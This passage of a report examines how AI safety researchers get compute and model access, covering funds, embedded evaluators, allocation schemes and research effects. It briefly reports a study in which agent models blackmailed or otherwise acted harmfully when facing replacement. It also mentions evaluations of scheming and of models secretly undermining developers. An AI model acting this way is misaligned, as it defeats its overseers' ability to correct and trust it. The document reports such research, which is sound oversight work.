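| $3.53, median advertised rate | 14.2 million | about 1,620 |
| $5.97, reserved from Amazon | 8.4 million | about 960 |

Even at the lowest price, the gift comes to only about 0.1% of the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. But it would give safety researchers 26 times the processing power of the CAIS cluster, enough each year for about 900 pre-training runs of 20,000 hours each. Each year's share is also worth more than the whole £27 million (about $36 million) Alignment Project.

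The gift also helps Nvidia. Its cloud partners run Nvidia's hardware, so some of the money may return to it as chip orders, and British researchers will build their experiments on its machines. The research will include work with OpenShell, Nvidia's software for running agents securely, and with a reference design called Sentry. OpenShell is open software, which should make it easier for others to check and reuse the results. But a group that wants to compare OpenShell with a competitor's product might wonder whether Nvidia's programme is the best place to apply.

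A five-year pledge lets researchers hire people and plan a series of studies. But Nvidia set the amount in dollars, so it will buy fewer GPU-hours if GPU rental prices rise. It is also only a pledge so far, and NAIRR's users have seen Nvidia's donated cloud time listed as paused. The gift provides chips but not access to closed models. A British group could use it to train and attack open-weight agents, but would still have to ask OpenAI or Anthropic for anything beyond what their customers get.

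### Giving money to someone else's fund

OpenAI has more control over its fellowship than over its contribution to the Alignment Project. For the fellowship, it sets the priority areas, reviews the applications and supplies the mentors. For the Alignment Project, it gave £5.6 million to a fund that UK AISI runs. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the money lets UK AISI fund more of the projects it had already vetted. Funders may score applications, but OpenAI does not make the final choice.

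The contribution would cover about 12 average-sized grants, or the stipends and compute for about 50 of OpenAI's own fellowships at the reported rates.

OpenAI gives two main reasons for supporting work it doesn't control, and both are good. First, company researchers have no particular advantage in many kinds of useful research, such as theory, and outside teams are more likely to test different assumptions. Second, current methods may stop working as AI changes, which would make outside ideas more valuable. OpenAI also argues that companies are best placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of compute, but this is true partly because they don't share them. A university group with the same access might do some of that work just as well.

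Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also back the Alignment Project, according to DSIT. DIGIT calls the £27 million a rounding error next to the trillions going into AI development. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and the whole fund would cover a little over six hours of that spending. A better test of the fund is whether good projects still lack money. UK AISI turned down more than 90% of applications, though some were presumably weak.

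In late 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founders of an industry association called the Frontier Model Forum, also joined several philanthropic donors to set up the AI Safety Fund with over $10 million. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 groups that shared more than $5 million, chosen from over 100 proposals. They included Caltech, Morgan State University, the universities of Toronto and Illinois, and specialist safety groups. One project was to build monitors that detect scheming (an AI agent secretly pursuing its own aims) without looking at the model's internal states.

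The Meridian Institute, an outside non-profit, managed the fund at first. The institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over. An association founded by AI developers now runs a fund for testing AI developers' products. Applicants had more reason to believe that the fund wouldn't favour the Forum's members when an outside organisation managed it, though the change doesn't mean that the Forum has favoured them. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrowly defined projects that address urgent problems.

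Neither fund names Meta or SpaceXAI among its backers.

### Who gets the newest models first

Companies often let selected organisations use a powerful new model before putting it on general sale. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic limited a new model to roughly forty organisations. The security argument for early access is strongest when a model can find weaknesses in other people's software, because trusted organisations then have time to fix the weaknesses before criminals can use the model to look for them.

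A restricted release delays independent safety researchers as well as criminals, because the company can't easily tell them apart. A university group that uses Claude through free credits has to wait for a restricted model until it goes on general sale. By then, the company may have studied the model for months and started training its successor.

It isn't clear how many of the forty organisations were academic or non-profit safety groups. Some non-profits get early access as testers instead. Anthropic reserves its non-public models for what it calls "a very limited number of pre-deployment testing partnerships", which are separate from the credit programme. The non-profits METR and SecureBio assess Anthropic's models or practices. OpenAI has chosen METR and three other specialist groups, none of them universities, to assess its unreleased models.

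Safety researchers have sometimes had access to a model before customers did. Anthropic gave Claude to some outside researchers in 2022, before it was on sale, according to its *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*. Claude was far less capable then, so misuse could have done less harm. Now that models are more capable, companies have more reason to be careful with early access, but outsiders also have more reason to want to examine a model before its release.

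### Working inside the company

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting a few outside groups work with their internal systems. This access is the most valuable support either company offers, because it gives researchers unreleased models and details of how the company trained them.

Anthropic offers outside researchers three levels of access, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a report by TechCrunch. At the lowest level, groups such as SecureBio do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Groups at the middle level see more and can publish without permission. So far, only METR has the highest level. Six of its researchers now have the promised laptops and office space, and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as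 they would to colleagues.

METR will publish its own assessments, and Anthropic has given up the right to block them. Anthropic can ask METR to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of a model's architecture, and not results that are merely embarrassing. METR can tell readers that it removed something and whether it thinks the request was justified.

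Anthropic compares the arrangement to the way bank regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. Unlike those inspectors, whom a bank cannot remove, METR is at Anthropic because the company invited it.

OpenAI signed agreements with four groups on 16 November. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will study alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the tests OpenAI gives its models after training. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse models while OpenAI trains them. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, but it will also publish its findings.

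Apollo's terms show how much detail such an agreement needs. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes them at length. A team of six will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. They will check four claims:

- Training did not encourage the models to undermine their developers.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- The models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
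- OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

For the first stage, OpenAI will provide training data, unreleased models, copies of models saved at different points in training, and the compute to run independent tests.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for a conclusion, but it cannot ask for removals just because a finding is unfavourable. The rule for information learned in conversations is stricter. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for instance from the system's records. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

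This protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, since an engineer may be wrong. It also means a true account with no written evidence may never reach the public in full.

Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access, but *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Huo, 2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. In HeadTopics' copy of the article, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She values interviews because employees can point out what an outsider has missed. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. None of the groups can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

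OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that there is no industry standard yet for this kind of access, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz is pleased that OpenAI chose capable groups and gave them serious questions, but thinks the terms fall short of Altman's promise. That seems a fair judgement of the two programmes as they stand, since METR's position at Anthropic is much closer to an employee's than Apollo's is at OpenAI.

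### What companies can take away

A research group that relies on a company's help may have to change its plans when the company's plans change. OpenAI's credits expire after a year, and researchers cannot renew or extend them. Both OpenAI and Anthropic can suspend an account for breaking their usage policies. Companies also retire old models, which makes it hard to repeat published experiments that used them. Anthropic sometimes lets researchers who ask use a retired Claude model at the normal price.

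Access to fine-tuning for closed models is even less certain. Anthropic doesn't offer it through its own API, and its credits don't cover the preview version available through Amazon. A group that needs to retrain a model is usually better off with open weights, because nobody can take back a copy it has already downloaded.

Some conditions are mild. Scientists who receive credits under a separate programme for scientific research, for example, have to take part in surveys and interviews, and Anthropic can publish the anonymised results. This takes time but gives Anthropic no say over the scientists' own papers.

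### Does company money influence the findings?

There doesn't seem to be a study of whether support from AI companies changes what safety researchers find. The terms of that support give companies several ways to influence research, but that isn't evidence that companies have done so.

The most obvious way is to delay or block publication, since both companies require some of their testers to get approval before publishing. METR's assurance that OpenAI's changes didn't alter its conclusions covers only one report, and readers can't see the reports that a company has persuaded someone not to publish.

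A company can also influence research earlier, when it chooses which proposals to support. Anthropic gives credits for work on topics it considers important, and its mentors suggest the fellows' projects. A mentor may know much better than a newcomer which experiments are worth doing. But if no mentor wants to examine a weakness in Anthropic's own plans, a fellow is unlikely to spend four months on it.

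Researchers may also censor themselves. More than a third of past fellows now work at Anthropic, so a current fellow who hopes for a job there has a reason to avoid upsetting the company. An evaluation group that wants another contract has a similar reason. These incentives can affect how they word their conclusions even without instructions from a company.

Company support doesn't prevent alarming results. Anthropic's fellows tested 16 leading models as agents in simulated companies. When the models faced replacement or a conflict between their goals and the company's, models from several developers resorted to blackmail and other harmful behaviour. Anthropic now uses the study to advertise the fellowship. However, the study is only limited evidence of independence, because a sponsor may find it easier to accept a finding that embarrasses the whole industry than one about the sponsor alone.

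A better test would compare sponsored and unsponsored studies of the same model to see whether the sponsored ones were more favorable to the company. Researchers could do this now for models on public sale, but it would be much harder for unreleased models, because everyone who studies them needs the company's permission.

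## What other ways of allocating compute are there?

A review panel or a company usually decides which outside researchers get free compute. Queues, lotteries and auctions in an artificial currency rely less on their judgement. American food banks have used such an auction to share out donated food since 2005. Governments could also make more compute available, for example by requiring data centres to reserve some for researchers. For groups that study the internals of large open models, the cheapest option is to share a single loaded copy of the model.

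### Panels, queues and lotteries

Expert review, which NAIRR uses, suits large experiments because a panel can give one group 20,000 GPU-hours and another group 12. But applying takes a lot of work. If each of the 800 applications to the Alignment Project took 20 hours to write, applicants spent about 270 hours for every grant. At $150 an hour, that is $40,000, which is tolerable for an average grant of £450,000 but out of all proportion to a request for $5,000 of GPU time. Applicants can also game a review by asking for more hours than they need or describing their work in terms the panel likes.

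A fair-share queue needs much less work. Approved users submit jobs whenever they like, and scheduling software puts the people who have used the machine least at the front. Slurm, the scheduling program on the CAIS cluster, can do this with a simple formula:

F = 2^(−U/S)

S is the share of the machine that a group is entitled to, and U is the share it has used, with older use counting for less. Suppose two groups are each entitled to half the machine, but one has recently used 75% of the machine's time and the other 25%. The heavy user scores 0.35 and the light user 0.71, so the light user's next job normally goes first.

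Administrators set each group's share, and the software can then allocate compute in seconds. It should track usage by project, because a lab could cheat by opening extra accounts if it tracked each person separately. Users may also do work outside their approved project once they have access, and CAIS suspends those who do.

Fair-share queues handle urgency poorly, since a group with a trivial job and a low U goes ahead of a group with an important job and a higher U. They can also leave large jobs waiting for a long time, because enough chips rarely come free at once. CAIS staff sometimes move a stuck job up the queue by hand, which helps but brings back the judgement that the queue was supposed to replace.

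In a lottery, reviewers remove the unsound proposals and draw the winners at random from the rest. New Zealand's Health Research Council began doing this for one type of grant in 2013. The Alignment Project could have done it with its 101 shortlisted applications, giving each a 59% chance of one of the 60 grants without needing a final panel. A lottery would have picked worse projects if the panel could reliably tell the best 60 from the other 41. Otherwise, it would have been just as good, and fairer to applicants the reviewers had never heard of.

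Groups could cheat in a lottery by entering several times. A group with three shortlisted proposals would have had a 94% chance of winning at least once, so a lottery needs a limit on entries. It also needs to discourage inflated requests. The organisers could make the odds inversely proportional to the hours requested, so that a request for 20,000 GPU-hours has a tenth of the chance of a request for 2,000. Winners would have to get all the hours they asked for, because a tenth of a pre-training run would be useless.

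### How food banks bid for donations

Feeding America, a non-profit, distributes about 300 million pounds of donated food a year to some 210 regional food banks. Until 2005, it allocated this food through a system very similar to a fair-share queue. *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (Prendergast, 2017) explains why it stopped.

A food bank moved up Feeding America's queue if it had received little food compared with the number of poor people in its area. When it reached the top, Feeding America offered it one truckload and gave it four to six hours to accept. It lost its place whether or not it accepted. Feeding America supplied only about a quarter of the food banks' food and didn't know what else they had. It once offered potatoes to a food bank in Idaho that already had a warehouse full of them.

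Prendergast, an economist at the University of Chicago, was on the committee that designed the replacement. It works like this:

1. Each food bank gets a budget of an artificial currency, called shares, in proportion to the need in its area.
2. Feeding America lists the available truckloads online at least two hours before each auction. It holds two auctions every weekday.
3. Food banks submit secret bids. The highest bidder gets the truckload and pays what it bid.
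4. At midnight, Feeding America returns the shares spent that day to all the food banks, again in proportion to need.

Food banks can save shares for later, but they can't exchange them for money. Smaller ones can borrow shares, or bid jointly for a truckload and split it. If nobody wants a truckload, a food bank can bid a negative price and earn up to 2,000 shares for taking it.

Some food bank directors disliked the idea at first. One of them, John Arnold, told Prendergast, "I am a socialist. That's why I run a food bank." He later became one of the system's most enthusiastic users.

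The auctions showed how different the food banks' needs were. A pound of cereal cost as many shares as 49 pounds of fresh produce, mostly because food banks already had plenty of produce. Food banks with good local donors bought small amounts of expensive food and left many shares unspent. Those with poor supplies got 66% more cheap food and 10% more expensive food than under the queue.

In a later paper, *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (2022), Prendergast estimates that the change made the food worth 21% more, or $115 million a year. Small food banks received 72% more food per client than large ones. Donations also rose by more than 100 million pounds of food, though a before-and-after comparison can't show how much of that the auctions caused.

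Prendergast helped to design the system, so a separate estimate is useful. Altmann's *Choice by Design* used bids from 2014 to 2017 to simulate both systems, and found that the auctions benefited food banks as much as a 32.7% increase in the quantity of food would have. About 88% of food banks were better off. Under the queue, food banks were roughly three times as willing to accept whatever they were offered, because they didn't know when the next offer would come. A researcher who can apply for free GPU-hours only occasionally has the same reason to take hours that someone else could use better.

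Altmann attributes 36% of the gain to bids, which let food banks show how badly they want something, and 48% to offering many truckloads at the same time, so that food banks could choose between them. A compute cluster could get some of the second benefit without a currency by publishing the next week's free machine time and letting groups pick.

The food banks were still using the auctions in 2025, according to Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food*.

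### Bidding for 100 GPU-hours

Suppose three research groups share 50 hours on H200s and 50 on older A100s, and each group has 100 tokens. The table shows how many points an hour is worth to each group. The cluster's managers can't see these values.

| Group | One H200-hour | One A100-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 10 | 1 |
| Fine-tuning | 4 | 4 |
| Evaluation | 1 | 1 |

The interpretability group needs the H200's larger memory, while the fine-tuning group can use either chip. The evaluation group has its own chips this month but will lose them next month.

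If each group got a third of each kind of hour, the total value would be 350 points. In an auction, the interpretability group spends all its tokens on the 50 H200-hours, at 2 tokens each. The fine-tuning group buys the A100-hours for 1 token each, and the evaluation group doesn't bid. The total value is then 700 points.

The managers then share out the 150 spent tokens equally. The interpretability group starts the next auction with 50 tokens, the fine-tuning group with 100 and the evaluation group with 150, so the evaluation group can outbid the others just when it needs to.

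The gain depends on groups wanting different things at different times. With only one kind of chip and a single auction, each group would bid all its tokens and get a third of the hours, as it would under an equal ration.

Prendergast gives two main reasons why the system suited food banks. Food arrives constantly, so a bidder who saves today will soon have something else to buy, and food banks expect to be around for years. GPU-hours also arrive constantly, but a research fellow who leaves after four months has no reason to save tokens, so it would be better to give the tokens to universities or permanent research groups. Many groups would also save for the weeks before conference deadlines. Bids in those weeks would be very high, which would at least encourage people with flexible plans to run their jobs in a quieter week.

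Setting the budgets would be harder than it was for food. Feeding America can count the poor people in an area, but nobody can measure in advance how much good research a group will do. A panel would probably have to judge each group once a year, though not every request. Groups might then exaggerate their plans to get more tokens, or secretly trade tokens for money or authorship of a paper. Three groups could also easily agree not to bid against each other, which would be much harder for Feeding America's 210 food banks.

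Large experiments are the biggest problem. A pre-training run of 20,000 H100-hours would occupy the whole CAIS cluster for more than ten days. If 50 groups had equal budgets and prices stayed steady, one group would have to save for about 17 months to buy that much compute. Feeding America lets small food banks borrow and repay the loan with at least half of their later income, but a research group might finish its experiment and leave without repaying.

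### Making companies provide compute

Dividing a cluster better doesn't increase the total compute available to researchers. To increase the total, governments usually pay for supercomputers or cloud credits, but they could instead make companies contribute.

Australia plans to require hyperscalers to give local start-ups and researchers access to compute on favourable terms, according to *Australia set to require data centers to power local AI development* (Maguire, 2026). A minister argues that Australia would otherwise supply the land and energy for AI and then have to import the AI itself. The rule isn't law yet. The government hopes to introduce a wider data-centre bill early in 2027, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Australia moves to legislate net-generator requirement for large-scale data centres*.

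In the United States, the AI Now Institute has proposed that if Congress won't ban data centres on federal land, they should at least have to be publicly owned. The institute hopes they could then support research that companies neglect.

A required share could be large by research standards. If a law reserved 1% of a data centre with 100 megawatts of computing equipment, the share would be one megawatt. Based on Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI, that runs about 900 H100-equivalents, which have 11 times the processing power of the CAIS cluster. IREN's five-year contract brings in $22 million a year for each megawatt, so giving the share away would cost the operator about that much. Operators might pass some of the cost on to other customers through higher prices, and some might build in another country.

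Companies could also obey the rule without helping much, for example by offering their oldest chips or machines that aren't connected to each other. "Favourable terms" would need a careful definition too, because a 20% discount on October's median advertised price for an H100 would be $2.82 an hour, more than neocloud customers were actually paying.

A government could also tax AI developers in chip time. The five developers in Epoch AI's estimates were using about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A levy of 0.1% of that compute would provide about 54 million GPU-hours a year, enough for nearly 2,700 pre-training runs of 20,000 hours each. Unlike a cash tax, the levy would provide the same number of GPU-hours when rental prices rose, but it couldn't pay for researchers.

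Nobody seems to have tried a levy collected in chip time. Unlike a cash tax, it might force a group testing OpenAI's models to run its experiments on OpenAI's machines, where the company could see what the group was doing. Researchers would also need to adapt their software to whatever chips each company provided, such as Google's TPUs.

### Buying chips together

Research groups could get better terms from clouds by buying together. A university or funder would sign a contract for several years and rent out the hours to members. Suppose it rents 128 H100s, which provide about 21,500 GPU-hours a week. A single group that needs 1,000 of those hours would leave 95% unused, while twenty such groups would leave only 7% unused.

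The saving depends on keeping the chips busy. IREN's longer contract costs about 55% as much per megawatt as its shorter one. If that difference were due entirely to the length of the contract, a pool would save money as long as its members used the chips more than 55% of the time.

If safety groups share a long rental contract, somebody has to take responsibility for all of it. When rents fall, as they did in 2024, members will want to leave and rent more cheaply elsewhere, so they should have to commit for the contract's full length. EuroHPC already buys supercomputers for several countries at once, but there's no obvious example of safety groups sharing a long rental contract.

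*Just Compute* goes further and proposes that a charity own the chips. Researchers would apply through a simple process, and donors could choose a field to support, though part of each donation might still go to whatever the charity considered most important. At 2024 server prices, $1 billion would buy about 32,000 H100s, not counting the cost of a building, electricity and staff. Renting that many at October's price would cost about $770 million a year. Owning them would therefore be cheaper within a few years if the charity ran the data centre well and researchers kept it busy.

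The main objection is still that researchers could spend cash on whatever they need most. A charity that owned 32,000 chips would also be stuck with them if better ones came out or if researchers began to need tokens instead. It could avoid most of the work of running a data centre by signing long rental contracts, which would make it a donor-funded purchasing pool. *Just Compute* is only an idea, but CAIS has shown that a charity can run a small version of it.

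### Sharing one loaded model

Researchers who want to study the internals of a large model normally have to load all of it onto their own chips, even for an experiment that lasts a few seconds. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) keeps one copy loaded for researchers to share. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus et al., 2024) describes how it works.

A researcher writes the experiment on an ordinary computer, using free software called NNsight. The experiment might record what one layer of the model computes, or change some of the model's internal values. In one example, changing three of these values makes a model output "lie" instead of "truth". NNsight sends the experiment to NDIF's server, which runs it while the model processes the researcher's text. The server sends back only the results the researcher asked for. The changes affect only that request, so other users still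 get the original model.

Anthropic's internal tool for similar work, Garçon, needed a separate copy of the model for each user because it let people run any code. NDIF users can safely share one copy because NDIF accepts only certain instructions, which the server can check and keep separate for each user.

*eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) describes a European pilot in which 16 researchers shared a cluster of eight GPUs in Germany for about six weeks. One model, with 70 billion parameters, took up five GPUs. Giving each researcher a separate copy would have required 80 GPUs, so sharing one copy cut the number by 94%.

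Five GPUs were enough because most requests were short. Even on the busiest day, the cluster received just over 700, or about one every two minutes. Sharing a model saves memory, but the chips still do the calculations for each request. If all 16 researchers had wanted to run long experiments at once, they would have had to wait or load more copies of the model. The cluster handled requests in the order they arrived, so one person with a huge batch could delay everyone else.

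The saving is bigger for larger models. NDIF's list of models includes Llama 3.1 405B, which takes up 810 gigabytes and fits on 16 H100s. Those GPUs cost about $31,600 for 30 days. If 50 groups shared them, each would pay about $630.

Sharing also saves time, because the model is already loaded. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that NDIF ran a standard experiment faster than a researcher's own machine did on models with 3 billion parameters or more. For smaller models, the delay from sending instructions over the internet outweighed the time saved.

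The European pilot had some technical problems. Models spread over several GPUs sometimes crashed, and large downloads were slow. The software also couldn't put two models on one GPU, so GPT-2, which needs less than a gigabyte of memory, took up a whole 48-gigabyte card.

NDIF is now free to researchers and teachers who have an American affiliation or collaborator, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. NSF gave Northeastern University $9 million to build it. The same money would have rented 16 H100s for more than 23 years, so a shared service is expensive to create even though each experiment is cheap. But others can reuse the software, as the German team did. Researchers can't use NDIF on closed models unless the developers agree to take part, and a group that wants to pre-train a model still needs a cluster.

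### Giving out access to models

In 2022, when the US government was still designing NAIRR, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit in Oxford, suggested that NAIRR offer access to trained models as well as chips. *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models*, by Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane, proposed an API through which researchers could study models hosted by NAIRR or by companies, and could use their NAIRR compute budgets to do so. The API would support fine-tuning and interpretability research as well as ordinary queries.

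They argued that this would be far cheaper than training models. A study of anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3, for example, probably needed less than $100 of compute. For about $9.5 million, the cost of training one leading model at the time, the government could give each of America's roughly 19,000 AI doctoral students $500.

The bias study used an estimated 400,000 tokens, which would cost $6 at the prices assumed earlier for a current model. But many safety researchers want to test agents, which use far more tokens. A student's $500 would pay for only about 45 of the 500 attempts in the long-task evaluation.

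GovAI's *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (Heim and Anderljung, 2022) also suggests ways to limit misuse. Researchers asking for a little compute would only have to describe their plans and sign a code of conduct, while large projects would face a longer review and perhaps outside audits. NAIRR would spot-check whether people were using their compute as promised.

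Parts of the proposal now exist. Researchers can ask NAIRR for OpenAI credits, and NSF reports that NAIRR resources support NDIF. In May 2026, Argonne National Laboratory launched a service that lets researchers across the country run models on its supercomputers (Collins, *ALCF launches first large-scale AI inference service for open science*). It was due to cover about 35 models, including open ones from Google, Meta and OpenAI, with around ten loaded at a time. Users have to wait for any other model to load, according to Globus' *New AI Inference Service Now Ready for Science at Argonne*.

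None of this gives researchers a general way to examine the internals of closed models. Anderljung and colleagues expected persuading companies to be the hardest part, and suggested paying them or offering strong security. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues think a company could offer NDIF-style access without giving away its weights. Researchers would still need a way to check that they were studying the same model customers use, because the company could give them a better-behaved version.

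### How the methods compare

The ratings in this table are rough judgements. The methods that add compute still need a panel, queue or other rule to divide it.

| Method | Speed | Fairness | Cost | Resistance to gaming | Large experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | Weeks or months | Depends on the panel | High for small requests | Medium | Good |
| Fair-share queue | Minutes to days | Equal turns, whatever the need | Low | Good if it tracks projects | Poor |
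| Lottery | Weeks | Equal odds for sound proposals | Low | Medium, with one entry each | Good for winners |
| Artificial currency | Hours or days | Depends on the budgets | High at first, then low | Medium | Difficult without credit |
| Required share of data centres | Years to set up | Depends on who qualifies | Falls on operators | Poor | Good if chips are connected |
| Levy in chip time | Years to set up | Depends on who qualifies | Falls on developers | Poor | Good if chips are connected |
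| Pooled purchasing | Months to set up | Members only | Low if chips stay busy | Medium | Good |
| Non-profit cloud | A year or more to set up | Depends on the charity | Very high at first | Medium | Good |
| Shared loaded model | Seconds or minutes | Good for eligible users | Very low per user | Medium | Large models, but no pre-training |
| Access to trained models | Seconds or minutes | Good if budgets are equal | Low, except for agents | Medium | Large tests, but no pre-training |

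A large pool should probably use several methods. For example, Nvidia's gift to Britain could pay for renting about 2,080 H100s at October's price. The organisers could use 64 of them to keep four very large models loaded for everyone, and put 1,000 in a fair-share queue for fine-tuning and other small jobs. The remaining 1,016 could complete about 440 pre-training runs of 20,000 GPU-hours each in a year. Only those runs would need full expert review, so reviewers could spend their time on the requests where a bad decision would waste the most compute.

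## How does access to compute change what gets studied?

Researchers with little compute mostly study small or open models, and leave questions that need large training runs or a company's own systems to the companies. Compute also affects research less directly, because funders decide which proposals get chips, and outsiders cannot safely build on company results they cannot check. Most of the evidence is correlational. One study measures a causal effect on who publishes AI research, but it cannot show how much of that effect came from compute.

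### Questions researchers can afford

In the 2024 survey by Khandelwal and colleagues, 70–80% of academics used GPUs to fine-tune models, run them or train small ones, and 57% used them to analyse models. Only 17% did pre-training experiments on models with under a billion parameters. Khandelwal and colleagues infer from respondents' dissatisfaction with their clusters that most would run more expensive experiments if they could.

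Skipping controlled experiments can leave a mistake uncorrected for years. When OpenAI released CLIP, a model that matches images to text, in 2021, researchers credited much of its success to the mathematical objective it was trained on. Controlled experiments published in 2023 showed that the objective deserved less credit. Khandelwal and colleagues argue that this mistake led the field to settle on one approach too early, although they can't show that academics with more GPUs would have found the answer sooner.

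Companies have largely taken over the training of large models. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson et al., 2024) analysed about 650 notable models and counted one as large if it was in the top quarter for compute among models of its time. Academic groups trained about 65% of the large models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. In 2022, teams made up entirely of company researchers trained about 81%. Newer figures show a similar pattern among notable models of every size. According to Allen and Taufer, companies produced nearly 90% of these models in 2024, and Epoch AI found none from academia.

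Academics seem to have moved towards cheaper topics and towards models that companies give away. Besiroglu and colleagues searched the abstracts of about 1.2 million papers from 2012 to 2021, in 25 branches of machine learning, for words such as "GPU" and "large-scale". When these words became 10% more common in a branch, the share of papers by purely academic teams fell by 1.73%, and by 2.76% in language modelling. At NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, the number of papers studying BERT, a language model that Google had released for free, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021.

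Both trends fit the idea that academics study what they can afford, but they have other possible explanations. Academic teams may have left language modelling because companies hired their members. And BERT was a very good model, so researchers with plenty of chips would have wanted to study it too.

Bucknall and Trager interviewed 12 AI researchers in 2023. Seven, all mainly based at universities, said that access to models significantly influenced which projects they pursued. One said their lab had passed over "entire projects" in favour of others. Another wanted to study how models respond to fine-tuning, but couldn't fine-tune the best closed models and found the largest open ones too expensive and complicated.

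The CSET survey suggests that researchers in general give up projects less often than this. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports its 533 responses from American AI researchers in 2022. Over the previous two years, 76% had at least sometimes revised a project because they lacked compute, but 43% had never rejected one for that reason. Researchers rejected and abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of compute. If their budget doubled, about half would first hire someone and about a fifth would first buy compute.

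A shortage of compute may therefore affect the design of a study more often than its topic. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, for example, kept its 70-billion-parameter models but trained each only once. However, the survey responses came from a pool of about 31,000 people, and those who answered may not be typical. Most also answered before ChatGPT made large language models central to the field. A researcher who knows they will never have 128 GPUs may also not bother to think of experiments that need them, and so never has to reject any.

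### Did compute cause the change?

To show cause, a study has to estimate what would have happened otherwise. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) tries to do this with 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019. In 2012, a neural network trained on GPUs unexpectedly won an image-recognition contest and made deep learning popular. This transformed AI conferences but had much less effect on others, such as those on mobile computing. The paper uses 47 of the less affected conferences to estimate how many papers each group would have published at the ten main AI conferences without deep learning, and compares this with the actual number.

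| Group | Difference in papers per AI conference per year |
|---|---|
| 46 large technology companies | +44.5 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40.2 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | +4.2 (could be chance) |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | −0.1 (could be chance) |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14.3 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5.6 |

When the credit for each paper is split among its authors, the losses extend to every group of universities below the top 50. With a different university ranking, the loss for those ranked 301–500 could be due to chance, but the loss for those ranked 201–300 remained.

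Ahmed and Wahed also tested their method where there should be no effect. For the large technology companies, they found none when they pretended the change had happened in 2009 or when they applied the method to software engineering conferences. This is fairly convincing evidence that deep learning caused the shift.

It is less clear that compute was the reason. Deep learning also made large datasets and experienced researchers more valuable, and the leading companies and universities had more of both. The evidence for compute in particular is also a correlation, based on comparing the words that different groups use in their papers. The main results count papers, so they show who took part in AI research more clearly than what they studied.

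Partnerships with companies may have reduced the effect of scarce compute for some universities. Ahmed and Wahed estimate that companies published about 26 more papers per conference each year with top-50 universities than they would have without deep learning, but only four more with universities ranked 301–500. A professor at a top university was therefore much more likely to have a co-author with access to a company's chips.

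A lottery for compute would give much better evidence of how access changes what gets studied. If a funder drew winners at random from the sound proposals, researchers could compare what winners and losers published over the next few years. With enough applicants, any clear difference in their topics or in the size of their models would be due to the award. NAIRR and the Alignment Project choose winners by review, so their winners probably differ from the losers even before the award.

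### Has AI research become narrower?

If everybody studies whatever suits the available chips, the range of topics might shrink. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) tested this in *A narrowing of AI research?*, using papers posted to a large public archive up to August 2020. They used software to sort the AI papers into several hundred topics based on which words appear together, and measured diversity in three ways. The first measure falls when a few topics take up most of the papers. The second, devised by Martin Weitzman, adds up how different the topics are from each other, regardless of how many papers each has. The third combines the first two.

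The first and third measures rose strongly after 2012 and levelled off from 2017. The second levelled off earlier in most versions. So the range of topics mostly grew while companies were taking over large models, and the "narrowing" in the title is closer to a plateau.

Company research covered a narrower range of topics. Klinger and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 1,000 papers with and without company authors, and the company samples were less diverse on every measure. The difference was much less certain when they compared 188 organisations and accounted for how much each published. Companies were narrower in 15 of 18 versions of that analysis, but the gap was clearly larger than chance in only five.

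Companies published relatively more on advertising, recommendation systems and making software run well on GPUs, while academics published relatively more on medicine, law and ethics. Safety research doesn't belong clearly to either group, because companies also published relatively more on adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make a model fail.

Company papers may also influence what others study. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) cites a 2024 study of AI conference papers in which papers from company teams were more likely to be highly cited. A student choosing a topic is likely to start with highly cited papers.

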